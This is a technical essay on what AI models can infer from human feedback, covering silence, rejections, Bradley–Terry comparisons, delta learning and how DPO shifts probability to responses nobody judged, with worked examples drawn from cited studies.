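$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{incorrect}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-.$$

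A punishment-focused trainer with $\mu^+ = 0.9$, $\mu^- = 0.1$ and an error rate of 10% stays silent after 82% of correct actions and 18% of incorrect ones, so each silence multiplies the odds that the action was correct by about 4.6. For a reward-focused trainer with the two μ values swapped, each silence divides the odds by the same factor. A learner that mistakes one trainer for the other will therefore become more confident in its errors with each silence.

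Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase away rats that approached from different sides of the screen. Of 227 training sessions, 125 were reward-focused, 93 were balanced and only six were punishment-focused. In the other three, the trainer rarely responded. Some of the volunteers came from groups of dog trainers, who often avoid punishment. But only one of 178 sessions was punishment-focused among people paid to train the same dog online, most of whom were balanced trainers. A learner would therefore be unwise to assume by default that silence means approval.

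A learner can try to work out what a trainer's silence means. It can look at situations where explicit feedback has already made the correct action clear, check whether silence tends to follow correct or incorrect actions, and interpret silence the same way elsewhere. A learner that did this reached perfect performance in significantly fewer steps than one that ignored silence. With punishments alone, it would first have to find some correct actions by elimination. This is feasible for a dog that can run in only four directions, but a chatbot has too many possible responses to rule out.

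### Punishment as a message

A learner who draws conclusions from a teacher's choice of what to reject assumes that the teacher meant to communicate something. Psychologists have often treated punishment instead as a way to make behaviour less attractive. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) devised a task that separates these two purposes.

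Participants had to teach cartoon dogs to follow a garden path to a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. Each of 24 dogs took a single step, and the participant responded with anything from an electric shock to treats. If a participant rewards every step towards the house, a dog that takes treats as a sign of the right direction will walk to the door, but a dog that only wants treats will do better by going back and forth along the path and never going in. A teacher who expected the second kind of dog would avoid creating loops that earn a net reward, but 36 of 39 participants created at least one.

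About nine in ten participants created a profitable loop, whether the scale offered physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, or only scolding and praise. People therefore used even electric shocks as messages. In a related study, *Punishment*, participants expected that a punishment with a clear message but no loss to the offender would work as well as one that imposed a loss.

A learner that treats a punishment only as a negative reward misses what the teacher meant by it, though that meaning can be ambiguous. Ho and colleagues found two main groups among participants training a dog. Fifteen responded to whether the dog's step was the correct one, while 16 responded to whether it had landed somewhere it was allowed to be. Walking the wrong way along the path was a mistake by the first standard but not the second.

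### Behaviour the teacher never saw

Silence about a behaviour also means little unless the teacher had a chance to object. Suppose that a teacher reads a given reply with probability p and objects to a bad reply, once read, with probability r. If the teacher never objects to good replies, silence multiplies the odds that the reply is acceptable by

$$\frac{1}{1-pr}.$$

When r is 0.9, silence from a teacher who certainly read the reply multiplies the odds that the reply is acceptable by 10. If the teacher reads only one reply in a hundred, the factor is 1.009. It is exactly 1 if the teacher never reads the reply or cannot recognise the fault, as when a reviewer has no way to check a factual claim.

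A learner that overlooks this can become confident for no good reason. Suppose the chatbot writes only brief replies, and the teacher draws rejections evenly from the bad ones among them. The rule "accurate and polite" and the rule that requires all three features forbid the same three of the four brief replies. Each of those three comes up with probability 1/3 under either rule, so the odds between the rules should stay even however many rejections arrive. But a learner that believes the teacher is sampling from all the bad replies will multiply the odds by 7/6 each time. After twenty rejections, all of brief replies, it will favour the rule that allows long replies by 22 to 1.

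More rejections of brief replies would only strengthen the mistake. To correct it, the learner needs to know which replies the teacher read, including those the teacher did not object to. It could then see that the teacher had never read the accurate, polite and long reply, and show it to them. If the teacher objects to 90% of bad replies, silence about this one would justify odds of 10 to 1 that it is acceptable. That is stronger evidence than ten rejections would provide, even under ideal sampling.

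## What a comparison between two responses identifies

A rejection at least establishes that a particular behaviour is unacceptable, but the comparisons in preference datasets do not establish whether either response is acceptable, how good either one is, or what made one better than the other.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most methods for learning from comparisons use the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each response i a reward $r_i$ and assumes that a person prefers i to j with probability

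$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A learner that knew the exact percentage could work backwards to the gap.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same number to both does not change the result. The added number can differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a reward model trained on comparisons is not an absolute measurement device. The same is true of DPO, because its loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model.

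Suppose a chatbot has written four responses to one prompt. People prefer A to C 73% of the time and B to D 88% of the time, and nobody has compared A or C with B or D. A's reward must then be 1 higher than C's, and B's must be 2 higher than D's. All three sets of rewards below satisfy these conditions. If a response is acceptable when its reward is above zero, the three sets differ in which responses are acceptable.

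| A | C | B | D | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | A, B, C |
| −1 | −2 | 3 | 1 | B, D |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −3 | A |

"B is better than D" is true in every row, but only B is acceptable in the first row, both are in the second, and neither is in the third. Whether A is better than B also varies from row to row.

Comparing a response from one pair with a response from the other would help, but more comparisons within each pair would not. If people were equally likely to prefer B or C, those two would have the same reward, A would be 1 above them and D would be 2 below. In general, the comparisons determine all the gaps if a chain of compared pairs links every response to every other, which the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives as the condition for identifiability. Without such a chain, each linked group has its own unknown constant. Even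 when all the responses are linked, one constant remains unknown, so the learner can rank every response but cannot tell where in the ranking acceptable responses begin.

Finite data can also make the best estimate of the gap infinite. If A wins all ten of its comparisons with C, a larger gap always fits the data better. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) cites a 1957 result by Ford that a unique, finite best estimate exists only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. With only two responses, this means each must beat the other at least once.

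A dataset with one comparison per prompt never meets this condition, and no chain of comparisons links one prompt's responses to another's. A reward model still gives every response a specific score, because it computes all scores from the text with the same parameters. The size of the gap within each pair therefore depends on how the model generalises, as does any comparison between the scores of unlinked responses.

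### An option to reject both responses

One way to fix the constant is to let people reject everything on offer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add this "outside option" to each comparison and set its reward to zero. The reward of a response y is then

$$R(y) = \log \frac{P(\text{choose } y)}{P(\text{reject all})}.$$

Suppose that 30% of people choose B, 4% choose D and 66% reject both. The rewards are −0.79 for B and −2.80 for D, so both are unacceptable. If instead 75% choose B, 10% choose D and 15% reject both, the rewards are 1.61 and −0.41, so only B is acceptable. Among people who choose a response, 88% choose B in both cases, so an ordinary comparison between B and D would give the same result in each.

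Rho and Lee define acceptability relative to the prompt, since people may tolerate flaws in a story that they would not tolerate in a factual answer. They tested the idea on systems that generate several responses and return the one with the highest reward. With ordinary comparisons, such a system returned more than twice as many unacceptable responses with 32 candidates as with 1. A version that used the outside option, and could decline to answer, reduced these failures by 70%.

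HelpSteer2-Preference offered annotators the label "Neither response is valid". According to Rho and Lee, it then excluded the examples with this label from training, discarding the evidence about where acceptable responses begin.

A bare rejection can also add information to a comparison if the teacher never ranks an unacceptable response above an acceptable one. If the teacher ranks B above D and rejects B, then D must be unacceptable too. If the teacher rejects D instead, B could be either acceptable or unacceptable.

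### When the missing information matters

Whether an unknown constant matters depends on what the learner will do with the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups all the reward functions that would produce the same data. Even unlimited data cannot show which member of a group is the true one. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every member of the group leads to the same result.

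An unknown constant raises or lowers the scores of all candidate responses to a prompt equally, so it doesn't change which one a system chooses as best. It can change whether a system judges any of them good enough to send.

Skalse and colleagues study agents that act over many steps, where people compare whole courses of behaviour by their total reward. (Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step.) Comparisons of complete courses leave the constant unknown, and they also leave open how the reward is spread over the steps. To see this, choose any function Φ of the agent's situation and add $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward for moving from situation $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. Over a whole course, nearly all the additions cancel:

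$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

If Φ has the same value k in every starting situation, every total falls by k and all the preferences stay the same.

This ambiguity disappears if people can compare fragments of behaviour of any length, including an empty fragment. The empty fragment has a total reward of zero, so it fixes the constant just as the outside option does. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every step that is possible in the environment, but not the rewards of impossible steps. Those rewards could matter if the agent later moves to an environment where the steps are possible.

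These results assume that people make mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The learner infers how much better one option is from how often people choose the worse one, so a teacher who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the options. Suppose a learner knows only the order of three outcomes. Their rewards could be 3, 2 and 0, or 3, 1 and 0. An even gamble between the best and the worst is worth 1.5, which is less than the middle outcome in the first case and more in the second. Real people's mistakes may follow some other pattern, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover a learner with the wrong model of the teacher.

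### What made one response better

Even if a learner knew every gap, it might not know the reason for any of them. Suppose that a teacher prefers a reply that is accurate, polite and long to one that is inaccurate, rude and brief. If the reward is a sum of contributions $w_a$ from accuracy, $w_p$ from politeness and $w_l$ from length, the learner finds out only that

$$w_a + w_p + w_l > 0.$$

The teacher may prefer one response only for its accuracy, but if the responses also differ in length, length alone could explain the preference equally well. More pairs that differ in the same ways would not help the learner distinguish these explanations, since each pair would give the same inequality.

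Unlike a rejection alone, a comparison lets the learner rule out features that both responses share. If the two are equally long, length cannot explain the preference, because it contributes equally to both. The fewer differences there are between the responses, the fewer explanations the learner has to consider.

The problem is severe when the same two models write every pair. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider datasets in which a larger model writes every preferred response and a smaller one writes every dispreferred response. Suppose that a proportion $p_c$ of the larger model's responses have some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, and a proportion $p_r$ of the smaller model's do. If the models write independently, a classifier that looks only at this feature can pick the preferred response with probability

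$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30% of the time, bullet points alone predict the label in 75% of pairs. Collecting more pairs from the same models would not reduce this figure. Measuring the figure over the whole dataset can hide the problem. If the larger model uses more bullet points in answers about maths and fewer in answers about coding, the two tendencies may cancel overall, but a language model can recognise the topic and use both to predict the label.

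Responses from two models can differ systematically in length or formatting. Curci and colleagues found that responses from Qwen3 4B were longer than those from Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs, by a median of 510 characters. In a dataset of responses from many models, judged by another model, the preferred response was longer in only 55% of pairs. For one pair of models, a simple classifier using only formatting separated the two models' answers to school maths problems almost perfectly.

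*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found similar problems in simpler agents. Irrelevant features, inconsistent preferences and incomplete observations can all make a learner more likely to infer the wrong reward. When an agent optimised that reward, it moved into situations unlike its training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

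People can reduce the ambiguity by giving reasons for their choices. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), ordinary methods soon stopped improving as the number of comparisons grew from 200 to 2,000, because the extra examples made them rely more on irrelevant features. A method that also used the stated reasons kept improving, and it still worked well when 75% of the comparisons had no reason attached.

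Another remedy is to include ties. If a teacher judges a long and a short response equally good, a learner can reward length only if another difference between the responses offsets it. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects ties according to how much each would change the model's reliance on features such as length.

### Pairs with labels but no direction

Li and colleagues study unordered pairs, which have the opposite limitation. The learner knows that exactly one item in each pair is acceptable, but not which one. Their results show how much the learner gains from knowing which item is acceptable.

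Such pairs may never let a learner distinguish between two hypotheses that have no acceptable item in common. For example, if the acceptable replies are either all the even-numbered ones or all the odd-numbered ones, the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on fit both hypotheses.

Chains of pairs help here much as they do in the Bradley–Terry model. If exactly one of 0 and 1 is acceptable, and exactly one of 1 and 2 is, then 0 and 2 must have the same status. Each linked group of replies therefore has only two possible labellings. In the even–odd example, though, the learner still couldn't tell whether the even or the odd replies were acceptable if all the replies were linked.

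A preference between the replies 0 and 1 would decide between the two hypotheses. If the teacher prefers 0 to 1, and never ranks an unacceptable reply above an acceptable one, the odd hypothesis must be false. This works because exactly one of the replies is acceptable under either hypothesis, which isn't guaranteed for ordinary preference pairs.

The missing direction can also matter when hypotheses overlap. In the chatbot example, suppose the learner knows that the rule requires accuracy or that it requires politeness, but not which. A pair with one accurate, rude reply and one inaccurate, polite reply fits both rules. So does a pair with one reply that is accurate and polite and another that is neither. A learner could see every reply that either rule accepts in such pairs and still be unable to tell which rule applies.

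Li and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens. They consider countable classes in which every hypothesis allows something and forbids something, and pairs that contain no errors and eventually include every acceptable item. A learner can identify the target in the limit if and only if the class meets two conditions:

- The learner could identify the target from positive examples.
- For any two hypotheses in the class, either one contains the other, or they share at least one item and together allow everything.

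The second condition works because a pair containing a shared item can fit both hypotheses only if both forbid its partner. If the two hypotheses together allow everything, there is no such partner, so the pair must contradict one of them. "Accurate" and "polite" fail this condition because both forbid inaccurate, rude replies.

With error-free data, pairs are therefore never more useful than positive examples for these classes. With errors, they can be. Suppose that every reply is acceptable except one. As noted earlier, a single mistake in a list of acceptable replies can make this class impossible to learn. But every correct pair must contain the forbidden reply, since one member of the pair has to be unacceptable. In Li and colleagues' example, the forbidden reply is 3, and the learner sees

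$$\{3,0\},\ \{3,1\},\ \{0,4\},\ \{3,2\},\ \{3,4\},\ \{3,5\}.$$

The third pair is a mistake. Reply 3 is missing from one pair, while every other reply is missing from at least four. The learner guesses the reply that is missing from the fewest pairs. As more pairs arrive, the count for reply 3 never exceeds the number of mistakes, while the count for every other reply grows without limit. The method works for any finite number of mistakes, and the learner does not need to know how many there are.

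The pairs are robust to errors here because each correct pair includes the forbidden reply, though nobody labels it. A list of accepted replies includes it only by mistake. Ordinary comparisons would not be as robust, because a teacher can rank two acceptable replies without including the forbidden one.

### Weak responses that improve a stronger model

A comparison can help train a model even if it does not show that either response is good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found this with pairs in which both responses were worse than what the model could write itself. They propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between the two responses, which they call the delta.

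Their main experiment started from Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. One small model wrote all the preferred responses, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote all the dispreferred ones. Nobody judged the individual responses. The researchers trained Tülu on these pairs with DPO and measured its average score on 11 benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Tülu's score after training |
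|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |

The best result slightly exceeded the 63.0 that Tülu's developers had achieved by using GPT-4o to rank responses from much larger models. The 1.5B model provides the clearest evidence for the hypothesis, because its responses helped even though it scored more than 11 points below Tülu.

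Imitation does not explain these gains. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues removed all responses by stronger models from an existing preference dataset and used the rest to train Llama 3.1 8B. Training it to imitate the preferred responses reduced its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. The direction of the preference also mattered. Training the same model to prefer its own responses over a weaker model's raised its score to 64.3, but training it on the reversed pairs lowered its score to 63.2.

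To explain how this could work, Geng and colleagues analysed a much simpler learner, a linear classifier. A student learns to prefer the labels given by one teacher to those given by a less accurate teacher. On average, each training step moves the student's parameters towards the better teacher's and away from the worse one's, so any error the teachers share cancels out. The difference between the teachers' parameters always points partly towards the truth, because the better teacher is closer to it, but part of that difference is unrelated to the truth.

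Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the true parameters and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy. Training initially helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle u, v\rangle,$$

where u is the student's error and v is the irrelevant component of the difference between the teachers. The left side is the useful signal, and the right side is large when the difference between the teachers reinforces an error that the student already makes.

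Neither teacher has to be better than the student. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, the left side is about 0.096. Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of randomly chosen teachers with these accuracies would improve the student when there are more than 2,000 parameters. Two random errors are almost perpendicular in so many dimensions, so the right side is usually close to zero.

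Besides the comparisons, this explanation therefore assumes that the preferred responses are better on average and that irrelevant differences between the teachers do not line up with the student's errors. The second assumption may not hold for real language models, because they are not chosen at random. If the student already writes answers that are too long, and the better teacher writes longer answers than the worse one, training could make the student's answers even longer.

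Curci and colleagues' results suggest that irrelevant differences can cancel the benefit. They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on response pairs from several combinations of a larger and a smaller model. Its average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.14 points, whereas training on the original dataset, which used many models and a judge, raised it by 4.80. Across their experiments, models trained on a single pair of generators became about 27 percentage points better at picking out the preferred responses in the training data, but their performance did not improve. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average score for three of the four models they tested.

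The evidence that style caused the failure is indirect, since Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain. Geng and colleagues had also succeeded with a larger OLMo 2 model. Training on pairs from two small Qwen models raised its score from 50.0 to 55.0, about as much as training on its original preference data did. Delta learning can work, but a difference in quality between two models does not guarantee that it will.

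Combining several model families may help. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate set of parameter changes on pairs from each of three families, then merged them. The merged changes raised Qwen3 8B's average score on reasoning benchmarks by 6.8 points, 2.1 more than the best single family did. This is consistent with the families sharing a useful direction but differing in irrelevant features, although Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to complementary skills.

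It is also unclear which differences in quality the models learn from. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of solutions to maths problems, in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. The model scored about 71.1% on maths benchmarks before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards in every case, even when it learned to prefer wrong answers to right ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. Reasoning quality would explain the gains from wrong-over-right pairs only if the wrong solutions were better reasoned in some respect. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from another feature of the pairs or from the training itself.

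A comparison does not show how far to go, even when the direction is right. Geng and colleagues showed this by counting sections with bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about 5.9 per response. After DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Training it to imitate the three-section responses instead reduced the number to 4.4, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of sections left it almost unchanged at 6.1. If the teacher had wanted ten sections, the comparisons would have been correct, but the model would still have written about 71 too many. The theorem for linear classifiers likewise guarantees an improvement only if training stops after a suitable number of steps.

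Pairs of very good responses can also do harm. When Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 paired with responses from the 32B or 14B version, Tülu's average score fell below its starting point. The probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses fell during training, and the researchers suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid responses better than its own.

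## Where probability goes when one output is pushed down

When training makes both responses in a pair less likely, other responses must become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. Nobody has judged these other responses, and the comparison gives no reason to favour any of them.

When a teacher rejects an output without showing a better one, a gradient step can take more probability from an output that nobody judged than from the rejected one. A learner that simply removed the rejected output would instead divide that output's probability among the others in proportion to what they already had.

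### One step against one output

Suppose that a model has four possible outputs, A, B, C and D, with a separate score for each. The teacher rejects D, and training takes one gradient step to lower D's log probability, which is

$$\log p_D = s_D - \log \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

The derivative is $1 - p_D$ with respect to D's own score and $-p_i$ with respect to the score of any other output i. A downhill step of size η therefore changes the scores as follows:

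$$s_D \leftarrow s_D - \eta(1 - p_D), \qquad s_i \leftarrow s_i + \eta\, p_i \quad \text{for } i \neq D.$$

The other scores rise because every output contributes to the denominator of D's probability, so raising any other output's score makes D less likely. More likely outputs contribute more to the denominator, so their scores rise more.

The table shows the effect of one step of size 1, first when the teacher rejects D and then, from the same starting point, when the teacher rejects A.

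| Output | Before | After rejecting D | After rejecting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.687 | 0.440 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.254 | 0.443 |
| C | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.095 |
| D | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.022 |

Rejecting D lowers its score by 0.98 and raises the scores of A, B and C by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.08. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by e raised to the change in score, then divided by the sum of these products, 1.592. A gains probability because its multiplier, 1.822, is larger than that sum, while B and C lose probability because theirs are only 1.350 and 1.083.

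A gains nearly nine percentage points, although D started with only two. Most of the gain comes from B, which loses 4.6 points, and C, which loses 2.6. If training had only deleted D and rescaled the rest, B and C would have risen slightly, to 0.306 and 0.082.

Repeating the rejection makes this worse. After five steps against D, A has 97% of the probability, B has 2.5% and C has 0.3%. The push on D's score does not weaken as D becomes rarer, because $1 - p_D$ gets closer to 1.

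For small steps, a simple condition determines which outputs gain. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the standard approximation for how a softmax responds to small changes in its scores:

$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\Big(\Delta s_i - \sum_j p_j\, \Delta s_j\Big).$$

Substituting the changes above gives, for any output i that the teacher did not reject,

$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta\, p_i\Big(p_i + p_D - \sum_j p_j^2\Big).$$

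An unjudged output therefore gains only if its probability and the rejected output's add up to more than $\sum_j p_j^2$. This threshold is the average probability of the outputs the model produces, and it is large when a few outputs dominate. Here the threshold is 0.457, so A gains, because its probability and D's add up to 0.62, but B and C do not, because their sums with D are 0.32 and 0.10.

If the rejected output's probability alone is at least as high as this average, every other output gains probability. Rejecting A, which has probability 0.60, therefore raises the probabilities of B, C and D. Rejecting an output the model often produces spreads probability among the others, but if the model almost never produces the rejected output, probability can concentrate on whatever was already most likely.

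### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this concentration the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They analysed a classifier that computes its scores from fixed features of the input. Its scores change according to the rule above, with a step size that also depends on the features. They proved that a step of any size lowers the probability of the rejected output and raises that of the most likely other output. Whether each remaining output gains or loses probability depends on how evenly the model spreads its probability and on how likely the rejected output was.

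They illustrated this with 50 possible outputs. When all 50 were about equally likely, rejecting one spread its lost probability evenly across the others. They then used a model that strongly favoured outputs 5 to 11. Rejecting output 11, the most likely, mainly raised the probability of three others in that group. Rejecting output 42, which had a probability of about one in 100,000, greatly raised the probability of output 11 and sharply lowered that of nearly everything else, including those three.

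Language models are closer to the uneven case. At each position in a response, the model selects from tens of thousands of tokens, most of which have almost no probability. A rejected response written by a person or another model may contain many tokens that the model being trained would rarely produce, so training often lowers probabilities that are already low.

In a comparison, however, training also pushes the preferred response up, which can cancel this effect. If each response had its own score, the two pushes would offset each other for every unjudged response, leaving its score unchanged. Suppose the teacher prefers B to D, and one step raises B's score by 1 and lowers D's by 1. B's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.54, while C's falls from 0.08 to 0.05. A, initially the most likely output, falls from 0.60 to 0.40 instead of gaining probability.

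In a language model, this cancellation is complete only where the two responses have the same preceding text. After they diverge, the model predicts the rest of the dispreferred response in contexts that never occur in the preferred one, so the upward push may not offset the downward push there. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this. Their proof covers only the downward push, so they needed experiments to see whether squeezing occurs in real preference training.

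"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on samples of 5,000 comparisons from two public datasets. It tracked the log probabilities of many kinds of response during training, including rephrasings of both responses in a pair and unrelated sentences. During DPO, the log probabilities of all these responses eventually fell, even though most of them never appeared in the training data.

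To find where the probability had gone, researchers recorded the log probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in each preferred response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This was faster than the log probability of the preferred responses themselves rose during *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. The model's predictions became more concentrated, but the tokens that gained probability may not be the ones that were most likely at the start, because the most likely token at a position can change during training.

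Ren and Sutherland also tested a counterintuitive remedy. They first trained the model to imitate both the preferred and the dispreferred responses, so that the dispreferred ones were less unlikely when DPO began to push them down. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one that had imitated only preferred responses, winning about 47% of comparisons between the two. After four passes of DPO on each model, it won 69% according to one AI judge and 60% according to another.

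The most likely tokens also gained less during DPO, as the squeezing explanation predicts. But the remedy doubled the number of responses the model imitated in the first stage, and this extra training could have helped in other ways. The comparison of answers used only one 1.8-billion-parameter model and one dataset.

### Weakening the push on unlikely outputs

Later methods reduce the downward push when the dispreferred response is already unlikely. DPO's push also weakens as the gap between the two responses grows relative to the reference model, but it does not depend on how unlikely the dispreferred response was to begin with. At the start of training, DPO therefore pushes just as hard on a response the model would almost never write as on one it writes often.

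The brake also acts slowly. With β at 0.1, the push is still 40% of its initial strength after the odds of the dispreferred response against the preferred one have fallen by a factor of a million. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that this leaves too strong a push on moderately unlikely responses. Working with models that take both images and text, they multiply the dispreferred term in the loss by a weight that approaches zero as the response becomes unlikely.

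Ordinary DPO left a 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a general test of image understanding unchanged at 84.9%, while their method raised it to 89.6%. They also changed the supervised stage and used mostly dispreferred responses from the model itself, but their separate tests of each component suggest that the weight contributed most to the gain.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the squeezing effect in a simple classifier, then likewise shrinks the push when the target's probability is extremely low. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead computes each gradient at slightly altered scores. This raised the probability of preferred responses and stopped the most likely responses from gaining probability.

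The problem also occurs in reinforcement learning when training lowers the probability of a model's failed attempts to solve problems. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that lowering one token's probability raises the scores of its alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that a model can lose valid but less likely lines of reasoning this way. The effect should usually be milder than in the example with D, because the model wrote the failed attempts itself, so they are less likely to contain tokens it almost never chooses.

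Pushing responses down can also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the upward and downward parts of DPO. The downward part had no clear effect on what the model finally learned about material like its training data, but later in training it did affect how the model handled unfamiliar material. It may therefore help DPO generalise better than imitation does, and removing it completely could do harm.

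### What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

Even without squeezing, the DPO loss would not determine what should happen to unjudged responses. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and dispreferred responses equal probability. The loss then depends only on the ratio of their probabilities in the model being trained. The table compares two possible models, with β = 0.1.

| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Everything else | DPO loss |
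|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.00000001 | about 0.99 | 0.22 |

The first model almost always gives the preferred response. The second gives it 1% of the time and otherwise produces something that nobody has judged. Yet the second has the lower loss, because it makes the preferred response a million times as likely as the dispreferred one, while the first makes it only a hundred times as likely. The loss would be the same whether the other 99% of the second model's responses were excellent answers or gibberish.

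Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, worked out which models minimize the loss in the simple case where each response has its own parameter and appears in at most one pair. The loss approaches its minimum exactly when the total probability of all dispreferred responses approaches zero while every preferred response keeps some probability, however small. A model can meet this condition while giving almost all its probability to responses that never appear in the data.

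The result holds for every positive β, because a wider gap always fits the data better when each pair has only one recorded outcome. Fisch and colleagues think their assumptions are more realistic than they may seem, because preference datasets often contain only one judgement per pair and language models have billions of parameters.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. PPO generates new responses during training, scores them with a separate reward model and penalises departures from the reference model. Xu and colleagues prove that any model PPO can produce from the comparisons also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO could not produce some of the models that minimise it.

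One published example has three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two 50% of the time each and never gives the third, and the only training comparison ranks the first above the second. A model that gives the first response 10% of the time, the third 90% of the time and the second never minimises the DPO loss. PPO rules this model out because its penalty for using a response that the reference never gives would be infinite.

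The example depends on the reference model giving the third response zero probability. If that probability were even slightly above zero, PPO could produce almost the same result when the reward model wrongly gave the third response a very high reward, and no comparison would contradict that reward. PPO therefore does not supply the missing information about unjudged responses, but its penalty discourages departures from the reference model.

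In real text, unjudged responses hold nearly all the probability even before training, because any particular long response is extremely unlikely. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, a typical preferred response had a log probability of around −130, or less than one in $10^{56}$. So the 99% in the table doesn't by itself show that training failed. That depends on which unjudged responses gain probability, and the DPO loss has no term for them.

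### How far training restrains the drift

Defenders of DPO can reply that although many models achieve a low loss, training may never reach the bad ones. It usually starts from the reference model, makes limited changes and stops long before the loss reaches its minimum.

This reply is strongest in the simple case that Fisch and colleagues analysed, where every response has its own parameter. A DPO step then raises the score of the preferred response, lowers the score of the dispreferred one and leaves the rest unchanged. Continued training therefore moves nearly all the probability to preferred responses. Gradient descent from an ordinary starting point does not reach the degenerate solutions, although they exist.

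Language models use the same parameters for every response, so a training step can also change the scores of unjudged responses and can even make the preferred response less likely. Fisch and colleagues show how this can happen in a model that scores responses only by counting their words. Training this model moves probability towards responses that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the preferred response from the dispreferred one.

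Xu and colleagues observed a milder drift in small neural networks with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each. The comparisons covered only some of the responses. In one case, DPO raised the probability of a response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also gave some responses outside the data too high a score, but PPO's penalty kept their probabilities low.

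They saw a much worse failure when they trained a 34-billion-parameter model on correct and incorrect solutions to competitive programming problems. Before preference training, the model solved 15.2% of the test problems when it could make 1,000 attempts at each and submit ten. After one pass of DPO it solved none, and many of its programs were meaningless fragments. Training with PPO instead raised the figure to 22.4%. Starting from a competent model is therefore not always enough to prevent this failure, though the results do not show whether squeezing, shared parameters or something else caused it.

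The reference model provides less protection in DPO than in the earlier objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived the method. That objective penalizes departures from the reference across everything the model might write. The DPO formula uses the reference probabilities of only the two responses in each pair. With finite comparisons, DPO keeps the reference as a starting point but loses the wider penalty. Fisch and colleagues point out that β can slow DPO's approach to a degenerate solution but cannot remove that solution.

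Early stopping limits the damage, but different pairs may need different stopping points. In the word-counting model, pairs of similar responses cause damage sooner than pairs of very different ones, so stopping early enough for the similar pairs can leave the model with too little training on the others. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments with their modified method, four passes of DPO gave better answers than either two or six.

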